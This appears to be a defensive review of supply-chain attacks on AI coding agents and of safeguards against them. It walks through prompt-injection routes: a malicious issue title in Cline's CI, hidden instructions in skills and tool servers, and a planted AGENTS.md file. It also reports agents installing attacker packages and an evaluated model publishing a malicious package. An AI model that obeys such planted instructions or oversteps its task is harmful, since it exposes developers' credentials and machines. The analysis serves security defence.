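Bagmar gives a Microsoft contact address, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. The results don't obviously favour Copilot, which lost the most prominent comparison. Bagmar and Saraf also built and recommend a pre-install check, so they had some reason to emphasise failures it would prevent. The runs predate newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

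Bagmar and Saraf repeated some scenarios in JavaScript and Rust with three combinations. The results were similar to those in Python but not identical, although the paper concludes that they match exactly. In Python, Opus refused to install from either the public or the local registry. In JavaScript, it again refused the public registry before installing, but it installed from the local one and warned afterwards.

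### Malicious examples in skills

Agents also act on documentation other than setup instructions. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put malicious code into the examples and configuration templates of skills. An agent that uses such a skill may copy the example into its own work and run it. The researchers used a language model to produce 1,070 skills from 81 handwritten ones, and asked each agent to process a file with each skill.

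Bagmar and Saraf cite this study as reporting success rates of 11.6% to 33.5%. Those rates count every run in which the agent wrote the malicious code, whether or not it then ran the code. The agent ran it in 2.3% to 27.1% of runs.

| Harness and model | Wrote or ran the code | Ran it | Stopped on a technical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
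| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The lowest figure in the range is misleading because it includes the 61% of Codex runs that stopped for technical reasons. Among the Codex runs that worked, the agent wrote or ran the code in about 30%. Excluding failed runs also raises the figure for MiniMax in OpenHands from 27% to 76%. Both corrections assume that the errors were unrelated to the attack, which may not be true of timeouts.

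Bagmar and Saraf contrast the range with a 0% rate when the same intent was stated as an open instruction. Qu and colleagues measured that 0% only for Sonnet in Claude Code, based on whether the code ran. In the same setup, hidden code ran for 25 of 1,070 skills (2.3%). Hiding the code in an example helped the attacker, but much less than comparing 0% with 33.5% suggests.

The harness also seems to matter, although Qu and colleagues call this comparison observational because Claude Code and OpenHands differ in many ways. GLM-4.7 ran the code in 2.4% of cases in one and 27.1% in the other. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model hardly depends on the harness, since only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But Sonnet's total executions rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. In most of the extra cases, Sonnet had presumably written the code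 in Claude Code without running it, and users would care whether the code ran.

Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its code. That skill changed pip's settings so that pip would also look for packages on an untrusted registry. The models treated this as a normal part of preparing a Python environment, as most of the agents did with Bagmar and Saraf's registries. The change outlasts the session, so the developer's later installations could get packages from the attacker's registry even if no agent is involved.

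### Why refuse one error message and follow another?

Every agent in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment ignored an error message that recommended a package. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration for 0DIN, Claude Code ran a command that an error message recommended. The two messages differed in ways that an agent could check, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Bagmar and Saraf's message claimed that a package called `data-utils` was missing. Neither the README nor the manifest mentioned it, and the project already contained a file that provided the same import. In their transcripts, the agents cite both facts as reasons for suspicion. In the 0DIN project, the message recommended running the program's own initialisation command. The setup notes also listed this command as a required first step, and the program wouldn't work without it. No new package was involved, so there was no package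 name or registry to question.

Agents therefore don't seem to distrust a message just because it reports an error. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks through error responses, reports that coding agents routinely act on such messages, and an agent that didn't could hardly repair anything. Agents may instead check whether the message fits the rest of the project. This helps when an attacker controls only the message, but the 0DIN attacker had written the whole repository and could make the message and the notes agree.

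Both results have weaknesses. In Codex, the project's own file often satisfied the import, so the error never appeared in some of the runs counted as refusals. The 0DIN case is a single demonstration. A direct test would keep the error message the same, vary only whether the README also lists the package, and count how often agents install it.

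## Have attackers exploited agents outside the laboratory?

Attackers have exploited coding agents in real projects, but most of the documented attacks didn't depend on the agent. Either the same package would have infected a developer who installed it by hand, or the malware was already running on the machine before it used an agent. In the two clearest exceptions, an issue title probably led to the theft of a publishing token, and a text file contained instructions for an agent to install malware.

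### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a CI workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue on the project's GitHub page, to investigate the problem and write a first reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow. It inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands.

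Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a stranger could use this to take over Cline's releases. The triage job itself couldn't publish anything, but it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. (A CI cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs can reuse them.) In outline, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a package.
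2. Claude installs it, and the package's install script runs the attacker's code on the CI server.
3. The code replaces files in the shared cache with altered ones.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which run with access to Cline's publishing tokens.
5. The attacker copies the tokens and can then publish a release under Cline's name.

Khan tried the first two steps in his own copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted install command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The nightly job's npm token could also publish ordinary releases, because npm ties such tokens to a package and Cline used one package for both.

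Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times, but got no substantive reply. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens in case someone had copied them. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working tokens for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

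At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish `cline@2.3.0`. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI assistant, to the user's machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News rated the overall impact as low, partly because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But whoever published it could have used the same token to send malware to the same users.

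The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced the release. According to an article listed in the AI Incident Database, the package usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the attacker could rely on ordinary installs and updates. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. If Cline had withdrawn it then, there would have been about 120 downloads at the same average rate.

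### Did the issue title lead to the release?

Cline confirms the flaw, the failed token replacement and the use of that token on 17 February. There is also good evidence that somebody tried the attack on the real project. Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and found a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan published the flaw. An account called `glthub-actions`, with an "l" in place of an "i", had opened the issue with a title containing an instruction for Claude to install a package. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

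The planted title contained an invented package name that also appears in Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the project, so the person behind the account probably found the flaw by watching his work. Cline's nightly release job then failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

The connection between these events is an inference. None of the three accounts includes a log of Claude's run on that issue, and nobody has traced the token from the nightly job to the person who used it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done and attributes the release to "a third party". Before the release, Khan said it was unclear how the attacker first got in, but thought the triage workflow was the most obvious route. Bargury is highly confident that one person did everything from the planted issue to the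 release.

Other reports treat the link as settled. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The timing can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the workflow by then, so the token must have leaked earlier. The Hacker News says it isn't clear who was behind the release, but that the attack Khan described is exactly what happened.

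The inferred sequence is still the most likely explanation, because the planted issue, the tampering and the release came in the order the attack requires. It is less certain that one person was responsible. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, partly because OpenClaw is harmless and the same account had just targeted a test repository where the company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. Even so, installing software on thousands of strangers' computers goes well beyond an ordinary demonstration.

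The New Relic attempt used an older form of this flaw, which needs no language model. The account put a command into the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a repository), and a conventional script would paste that name into a shell. At Cline, the agent was the component that could turn an issue's title into a command, so the attack wouldn't have worked by that route if the workflow had only attached labels to issues.

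### PromptMink and the commit by Claude

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink. The attackers published npm packages that offered functions for cryptocurrency projects. These bait packages contained no malicious code themselves, but they depended on another of the attackers' packages, which searched the machine for files likely to contain passwords or wallet keys and sent those files to the attackers. Later versions also gave the attackers remote login access and copied entire projects.

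This division let the bait packages keep their reputation when npm found the malware. On 7 October 2025, npm removed the malicious package `@hash-validator/v2`. The attackers released the same code that day as `@validate-sdk/v2` and changed a bait package to depend on it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added one of the bait packages to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program. News reports differ on which package it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* names `@validate-sdk/v2`, and the first paragraphs of Pezo's report can be read the same way. His detailed account says the commit added `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which then brought in `@validate-sdk/v2` as a transitive dependency.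 That version fits the design of the campaign, and it means that neither Claude nor a human reviewer would have seen the malicious package's name in the manifest.

The dates differ because they refer to different events. ReversingLabs traced the campaign's first package to September 2025. The Hacker News (2026) gives October 2025, which is correct for `@validate-sdk/v2`, and the commit followed in February 2026. Panther, another security company, dates the start of the campaign to 19 February 2026, counting from two other packages. The campaign Pezo describes must have begun earlier, because npm had already removed some of its packages in October 2025.

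ReversingLabs attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, based on the servers used, the targets chosen and the persistent development of a single package. Infosecurity Magazine says the group is also known as APT37 or Reaper. This is probably a mistake, because Pezo doesn't use those names and security companies normally apply them to a different North Korean group. The attribution to Famous Chollima is reasoned, but it is one company's judgement.

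Pezo's claim about the role of AI is harder to support. He says that the packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people, but he gives no figures for either. Later, he says only that agents "might have been" the real targets. His evidence is that the packages had elaborate README files full of boasts about how well they worked, and that ReversingLabs found two cases of AI systems using them. The other case involved a bot called Zora, which wrote on a forum for AI agents that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency.

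A persuasive README also appeals to people, and ReversingLabs links the same group to an earlier campaign that used fake job interviews to get developers to run malicious code. The commit also doesn't show who chose the package, because Claude Code can add a co-author line whether the model chose the package or the developer asked for it by name. Pezo does identify one advantage of targeting models: attackers can test a README on them before publishing it. The attackers clearly used language models, since one README still contained a model-generated question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit".

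The malware would have run for anyone who installed and used the bait package, with or without an agent, though an agent may have made installation more likely. Pezo doesn't report that anyone lost money through openpaw-graveyard.

### Malware that uses agents already on the machine

Some attackers break into a machine by conventional means, then use an agent already installed there. The best-known early case was in August 2025, when attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. An install script in these versions stole access tokens with ordinary code. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with approval prompts turned off, and told them to search for files that might contain wallets or keys.

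A later attack used the same method through an altered editor extension for Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The attackers published the extension using an access token they stole from the project. According to HEAL Security, the extension had Claude, Codex, Gemini and two other assistants search the developer's machine, each running with its most permissive setting.

An agent is useful for this kind of search because it can judge what a file is for, while a script needs a list of names or patterns. But in both cases, the attacker's code was already running with the user's access and could have done a cruder search itself. The agent's prompt came directly from a program on the machine, so filters on web pages and repository files wouldn't have caught it.

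In February 2026, Socket reported a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE that involved at least 19 malicious npm packages. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the malware added a new tool server, a program that offers an agent extra functions, to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other programs. The server's three tools looked harmless, but each contained hidden instructions for the agent to read login keys and cloud credentials and save copies for later theft. The Hacker News doesn't report how often agents followed these instructions. The attackers didn't need them to, because the malware's first stage stole credentials directly.

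The Mini Shai-Hulud worm of 2026, malware that spread by itself through package registries such as npm and PyPI, used agents to keep itself running. The security company Tenable found that it searched the home directory for the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and other coding tools, and added a hook to each. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. These hooks ran the malware again every time the developer started a session.

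In this case, the harness runs the hook because it is specified in the settings, and the model makes no decision. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore not stop the attack. Removing the infected package may not help either, because the hook is in a different file.

In July 2026, researchers at GMO Flatt Security found a similar worm in packages belonging to AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. Some of the packages were downloaded millions of times a week. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) explains that the worm changed the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other tools so that opening an affected repository would run its code again. The worm could also restart itself by ordinary means on Linux, macOS and Windows, so a developer without a coding agent would have had the same infection but fewer places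 to remove it from.

### The instruction file aimed at Codex

In October 2026, the company Forever Security described an attack that required an agent. Forever Security's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package. The agent was working in the Downloads folder, where it had read a rules file called AGENTS.md.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file was 13 KB long, was written for Codex, and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions to change Codex's settings for the whole computer, which would affect later sessions in other projects, and then to install the package. Nobody knew how the file had got into the Downloads folder. The researchers point out that a website can save a file there without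 asking, but they didn't establish that this had happened.

Operating systems usually ask for approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet. A text file doesn't trigger that check, because it does nothing until a person or an agent acts on it. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

Forever's researchers reproduced the attack in the laboratory and found that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Outside the laboratory, there was a single attempted installation, which Forever's software blocked.

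Reports of the case also mention an attack on Claude Code that worked differently and succeeded about half the time. The researchers wrote a file that got Claude Code to send its traffic, including the user's login token, through a server they controlled. Nobody has reported finding a file like it on a customer's machine.

Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and that their copies of Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These figures give some idea of how many people might be exposed, but without the number of customers or the total number of sessions, it is unclear how typical the habit is. Forever's customers are companies that buy software to monitor their agents, so they may use agents more than most.

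### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours. Cursor estimated that it affected up to 5,000 users (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*). The attack used an agent's name but did not involve a model reading a malicious instruction or choosing a package.

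The attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the extension's normal functions started, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The code tried to give the attacker remote login access and sent back details of the machine, including the names of stored credentials but not their values. The remote login failed on most Mac and Windows machines because it depended on a service that only an administrator can switch on. But the attacker's key and startup files could remain even after the user updated the extension.

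Early reports said the backdoored extension came from Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors share. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that Phorion, the security company that made this claim, later corrected the source to Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor also said that version 2.1.312 was affected, in addition to 2.1.313. The backdoored copy appeared under Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace, and as of 2 November neither Anthropic nor Cursor had explained how. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's own systems were not compromised.

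An attacker could have done the same with any popular extension. Coding agents mattered here only because many developers install them, often with automatic updates on. Cursor turns these updates on by default. The SANDWORM_MODE attackers also exploited this popularity by giving packages names such as `claud-code` and `cloude-code`.

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured cybersecurity evaluation, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). No outside attacker was involved, so the case shows that an agent can itself be the source of a supply-chain attack, but not that criminals have used one in this way.

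### How much do agents add to ordinary supply-chain crime?

The table compares the attacks by what the agent did. "Without an agent" means a developer did the same work by hand on the same machine.

| Case | What the agent did | Would the attack have worked without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Searched for valuable files when the malware told it to | Mostly; ordinary code stole the access tokens |
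| Cline, early 2026 | Probably installed a package named in an issue title | Not by this route |
| PromptMink, February 2026 | Co-authored the commit that added the bait package; it is unclear who chose it | Yes, if the developer had picked the same package |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Was offered tools with hidden instructions; no report of whether it obeyed | Yes; the malware also stole credentials directly |
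| Trivy extension | Searched the machine when the extension told it to | Probably, with a cruder search |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 2026 | Made no decision; the harness ran a planted command | Yes, but without this way of restarting |
| Codex instruction file, October 2026 | Tried to install a malicious package | Very unlikely; a person would have had to follow the file |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Nothing | Yes |

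These cases can't show how common attacks through agents are. Researchers may miss many attacks, because a registry receives much the same request whether an agent or a person runs the install command. Bargury found the planted Cline issue only because a public archive had kept a copy, and Forever found the Codex file because its software was monitoring the agent. An attack that steals a token from an unmonitored laptop might leave nothing unusual in the logs.

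Published reports may also exaggerate the role of agents. Security companies wrote most of them, and several of those companies sell products that protect agents or check packages. A story about Claude adding malware to a project attracts more attention than one about a developer choosing a bad package, so the companies have a reason to look for the first kind. For example, some reports called the npm flood of August 2026 slopsquatting without evidence that any model had suggested the package names.

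To compare the risk of an agent's installation with that of a person's, researchers would need to know the share of all package installations that agents perform (*a*) and the share of malicious installations that they perform (*b*). The relative risk is [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)]. If agents perform 40% of all installations and 40% of the malicious ones, the ratio is 1, and an agent's installation is as likely to be malicious as a person's. If they perform 60% of the malicious ones instead, the ratio is 2.25. Even with a ratio of 1, agents would add to the total harm if they caused more installations overall.

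None of the reports on these attacks gives either share. PromptMink might have been a useful case for estimating them, because its packages were on npm for months and Pezo believes they worked better on agents than on people. But ReversingLabs counted packages and versions, not victims, and it identified two users, both through public traces of AI activity. Developers who installed the same packages by hand would have been much harder to find.

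## Which safeguards prevent or limit the harm?

Most of these attacks would also have worked on a person, and most of the safeguards against them existed before coding agents. But an agent can install a package and run its code within seconds, which leaves safeguards less time to work. A safeguard therefore has to act before the install command runs, limit what the agent and the package can reach, or make the damage easier to repair.

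### Instructions to the model

The easiest safeguard to add is a security instruction in the prompt or the rules file. Bagmar and Saraf tested three such instructions on three GPT-5 models in Codex, running each instruction five times per model. The first instruction was to be careful about security, and the second was to verify package names and sources. The third was to flag any registry other than PyPI and to ignore packages suggested only in an error message.

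| Instruction | Caught a registry hidden in the requirements file | Refused a vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful | 33% | 0% |
| Verify names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag registries other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The real gain on registries is probably smaller than 93 points. In the main experiment, the same three models caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs with no instruction. The third instruction also names the exact pip option that the attack used, so the result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. An agent that follows this one would probably also raise a false alarm about PyTorch's own widely used registry. Bagmar and Saraf don't report how often the instructions caused false alarms.

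None of the three instructions mentioned versions, and every agent installed the vulnerable version of `urllib3`, although one remarked that it was "quite old". Bagmar and Saraf then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known flaws, and refusals rose from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. This test covered only one model and one package, with an old flaw that was probably in the model's training data. The model couldn't recognise a newer flaw without looking it up.

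The result seems to conflict with Wang, Wu and colleagues' finding that asking models to avoid flawed versions hardly helped. But their models had to recall a safe version number, while Sonnet only had to recognise a bad one in a file, which is presumably easier.

OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes sample instructions for AI code assistants. One is not to add packages that "may be malicious or hallucinated", which helps little if the model can't recognize them. A more practical one is to install packages with the official package manager. Agents that did so in the YUL experiment mostly got current versions, because the package manager looked them up. OpenSSF says its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and it invites people to test them.

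### Checks that run before the install

A hook that the harness runs before each command doesn't depend on the model remembering an instruction. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It intercepts each `pip install` command and makes seven checks:

1. Is the name a near miss for a popular package?
2. Does the package exist on PyPI?
3. Did its first release appear less than 30 days ago?
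4. Does the command use an untrusted registry?
5. Does a requirements file contain another registry or a flawed version?
6. Does the command point pip to a different configuration file?
7. Does the chosen version have a known flaw that a later release fixes?

If any check finds a problem, the hook blocks the command and returns the reason to the model. Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on eleven attacks, and it caught ten. It missed the error message recommending a package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks legitimate. Every agent had refused that package without the hook's help. The hook also caught the vulnerable versions, which no agent had refused in the main experiment, so the hook and the models each catch some attacks that the other misses.

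Bagmar and Saraf built the hook for these attacks, so the score shows that it works as designed, not how well it would handle an unfamiliar attack. It is also unclear how the hook caught the build-file attack, one of its ten catches. The README told the agent to run `make setup`, but by their description the hook ignores any command that isn't a pip install. Perhaps it catches the attack only when the agent runs pip itself. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that the hook doesn't cover commands such as `uv sync`, which install packages without naming them, and suggest that a finished product should check the full set of packages about to be installed.

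In a test for false alarms, the name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, or 0.5%. Each of the five has a name one character away from that of another real package, as `tomli` is from `toml`. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports an estimate by Bloom Security that agents install up to about 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. At a rate of 0.5%, that would mean up to about two false alarms a month.

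The true number of alarms could be higher, because less popular packages may trigger the name check more often, and any package less than 30 days old triggers the age check. The hook's list of trusted addresses also includes only PyPI's, so a team that uses PyTorch's registry or a private one would get an alarm for every install from it until they added it to the list. Still, answering a few alarms takes far less effort than approving every install.

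The hook can't detect malicious code in a package with an ordinary name and no published flaw. Its age check uses the date of the package's first release, so it also passes an hour-old version of an established package. Sharma and colleagues mention two tools, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, that block packages listed in a malware database, so they help only after somebody has reported the malware.

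### YUL and stale versions

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks for outdated versions when an agent is about to write a manifest or run a command that names a version. It looks up the newest stable release in the registry and blocks the step if the agent has chosen an older version, a range that excludes the newest one, or a package that doesn't exist. It then gives the agent a correction and checks the next attempt.

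The table shows how many runs with an outdated first choice ended on the latest release.

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go modules | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

These are new runs with YUL switched on, and their totals of 42 and 54 match the earlier totals by coincidence. The count understates YUL's effect because it covers only the main package in each task. For example, YUL corrected four GitHub Actions steps in one DeepSeek run, but that run counts only once.

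Two of the three Opus failures came from a section of the Cargo manifest that YUL doesn't read. In the third, Opus needed an older version for compatibility. Both DeepSeek failures occurred because YUL recommended releases from after DeepSeek's training, and DeepSeek sometimes flagged the message as a possible prompt injection. It did so in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 Maven runs, and in one case its output stated that version 7 of a tool didn't exist.

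Opus never objected in this way. Claude Code tells its model to treat hook messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode returned YUL's message as an ordinary error that didn't identify its source. So a model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may also reject a safeguard's advice, unless the harness shows where the advice came from.

There were five failures in 96 runs, so Sharma and colleagues' claim that YUL "guarantees" agents never use stale packages is too strong. YUL also accepts version ranges such as `>=2.31.0`, and the package manager may still install an old version in that range if a lockfile specifies it. YUL can't read manifests that are programs, such as `setup.py`.

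YUL blocks hallucinated packages that nobody has registered. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Maven package without looking it up, YUL stopped the edit. But YUL would accept the same name if an attacker had registered it, because it doesn't check whether a package is malicious.

### Limits on what can be installed

A lockfile can include a hash for each package, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The package manager recalculates the hash after downloading the file and refuses to install the file if the hashes differ. This blocks unexpected new versions and substituted files. For example, in Bagmar and Saraf's dependency confusion attack, a lockfile with the hash of the genuine `pytest` would have blocked the attacker's copy.

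A lockfile doesn't protect against a package the agent is adding for the first time. The package manager records the hash of whatever it downloads, so if the first copy is malicious, the lockfile pins that copy. An agent can also regenerate the whole file unless the harness or the build server prevents it. Until somebody updates the lockfile, it blocks fixes too.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends specifying GitHub Actions by a commit's identifier instead of a tag such as `v4`. Whoever controls the project can move a tag to different code, but the identifier always refers to the same code. YUL's corrections for GitHub Actions also use commit identifiers.

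Disabling install scripts would have stopped the malicious code in the Nx releases and the unwanted installation in the Cline release. It doesn't stop code that runs when a program imports the package, and some legitimate packages won't work until somebody approves their scripts.

Restricting registries works best at the network level. A README or build file can change the package manager's settings, but it can't give the machine access to an address that the network blocks. If a company lets its agents reach only its own mirror of PyPI, they can't reach Bagmar and Saraf's untrusted registry, whichever model or harness they use. This doesn't help with a malicious package that the mirror copies from PyPI. OWASP therefore also recommends a list of approved packages, which is safer but requires somebody to assess each new one. The amount of work is hard to predict because the two counts of how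 often agents add packages differ by a factor of about nine.

Some registries also verify where a release came from. With npm's Trusted Publishing, a package's owner can authorise builds from a particular repository to publish releases without a long-lived token. According to Adebayo, Bloom Security found that npm identified the repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, which exposed more than 1,500 packages to takeover. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after the flaw was reported. Even without such flaws, verifying a release's origin doesn't show that its code is safe.

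### How long should a new version wait?

A cooldown gives people time to find any malware in a new version before projects install it. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the attacker's window of opportunity lasted less than a week. The sample is small and includes only attacks that people noticed, so it may make detection look faster than it is.

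Recommended waits before installing a new release range from hours to weeks. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises waiting at least three hours. That would have been just long enough to avoid the 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python package. Bagmar and Saraf report that people downloaded its malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours. A three-hour wait would have been too short to avoid the unauthorised Cline release, which was available for eight hours.

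If a bad release is available for *T* hours and is installed at a steady rate, waiting *d* hours before each installation prevents a fraction *d* ÷ *T* of those installations, up to 100%.

| Wait | Where it applies | Bad release up for 3 hours | Up for 8 hours | Up for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | CISA's minimum | 100% | 38% | 1% |
| 1 day | pnpm's default since version 11 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
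| 3 days | Dependabot's current default | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 7 days | The usual choice of early Dependabot adopters | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 21 days | Snyk's automatic upgrades | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pnpm default comes from *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, where mcollina argues that a one-day wait is enough for most attacks. The seven-day figure comes from *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* by Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026). They examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown in the ten months to April 2026, when Dependabot had no default wait. Among those that kept a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. A warning from a security tool prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure whether the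 cooldowns stopped any attacks.

Dependabot's cooldown applies only to its own pull requests. An agent that runs `npm install` on a laptop bypasses it, so the cooldown has to be set in the package manager too. npm, pip and uv offer this option. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that Cargo's version is still experimental and Go's is under discussion, and its author found no proposal for Maven or Gradle.

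Cooldowns also depend on somebody examining new releases while everyone else waits. If victims were the main source of reports, universal cooldowns would only delay discovery. Automated monitoring makes this less likely. For example, StepSecurity flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. But PromptMink's packages stayed on npm for months, so a one-week wait would have done little against them.

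### The latest version or a cooldown?

In its sample instructions, OpenSSF tells assistants to "prefer the latest stable release", and YUL enforces that preference. A cooldown instead blocks the latest release until it has been out for some time. Cooldowns do leave projects on vulnerable versions for longer, as Sharma and colleagues object, but taking every release immediately exposes projects to malicious ones.

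The better choice depends on four quantities:

- *m* is the chance that a new release is malicious.
- *c* is the share of malicious releases that somebody removes during the wait.
- *f* is the chance that the new release fixes a security flaw in the version the project has now.
- *x* is the chance that somebody exploits that flaw in the project during the wait.

If both kinds of attack would do equal damage, waiting is safer when *m* × *c* is greater than *f* × *x*.

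Suppose one release in 100,000 is malicious, waiting a week catches 80% of those, and one release in 50 fixes a relevant flaw. Waiting is safer unless the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw during that week is above 1 in 2,500. If the release is known to fix a flaw, the threshold falls to 1 in 125,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a wait that makes sense for routine updates can be wrong for a security fix.

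Several tools therefore exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot's security updates skip it, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a published flaw. But a maintainer may release a fix before anyone publishes the flaw, and until then the cooldown applies to the fix as it does to any other release. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Maven, notes that Dependabot's security updates start only after the flaw is published.

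The same study found that many projects adopt security releases very late even with Dependabot, because a developer still has to merge the change. A cooldown of a few days matters less in a project that already takes months to merge fixes.

For agents, the conflict is also smaller than it sounds. Models typically recall versions that are many months old, so an agent that took the newest release that is at least a week old would avoid nearly all of that staleness. A sensible rule would be to use that release, or a newer one if it fixes a published flaw in the project's current version.

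YUL doesn't yet work this way. If an agent has to specify an exact version, YUL accepts only the latest release, while a cooldown in the package manager rejects that release if it is too new. With both switched on, the agent could be unable to install the package until the cooldown ends. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this combination. The simplest fix would be for YUL to look up the newest release that has passed the cooldown.

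### Limits on the running agent

A sandbox limits the damage when a bad package gets through or the agent makes a mistake. OWASP recommends running agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, without access to login keys or cloud settings. It also recommends blocking outbound network access when the task doesn't need it. In the Claude Code case, a sandbox that checked each file's real location and allowed changes only inside the mirror would have protected the 48,218 live files.

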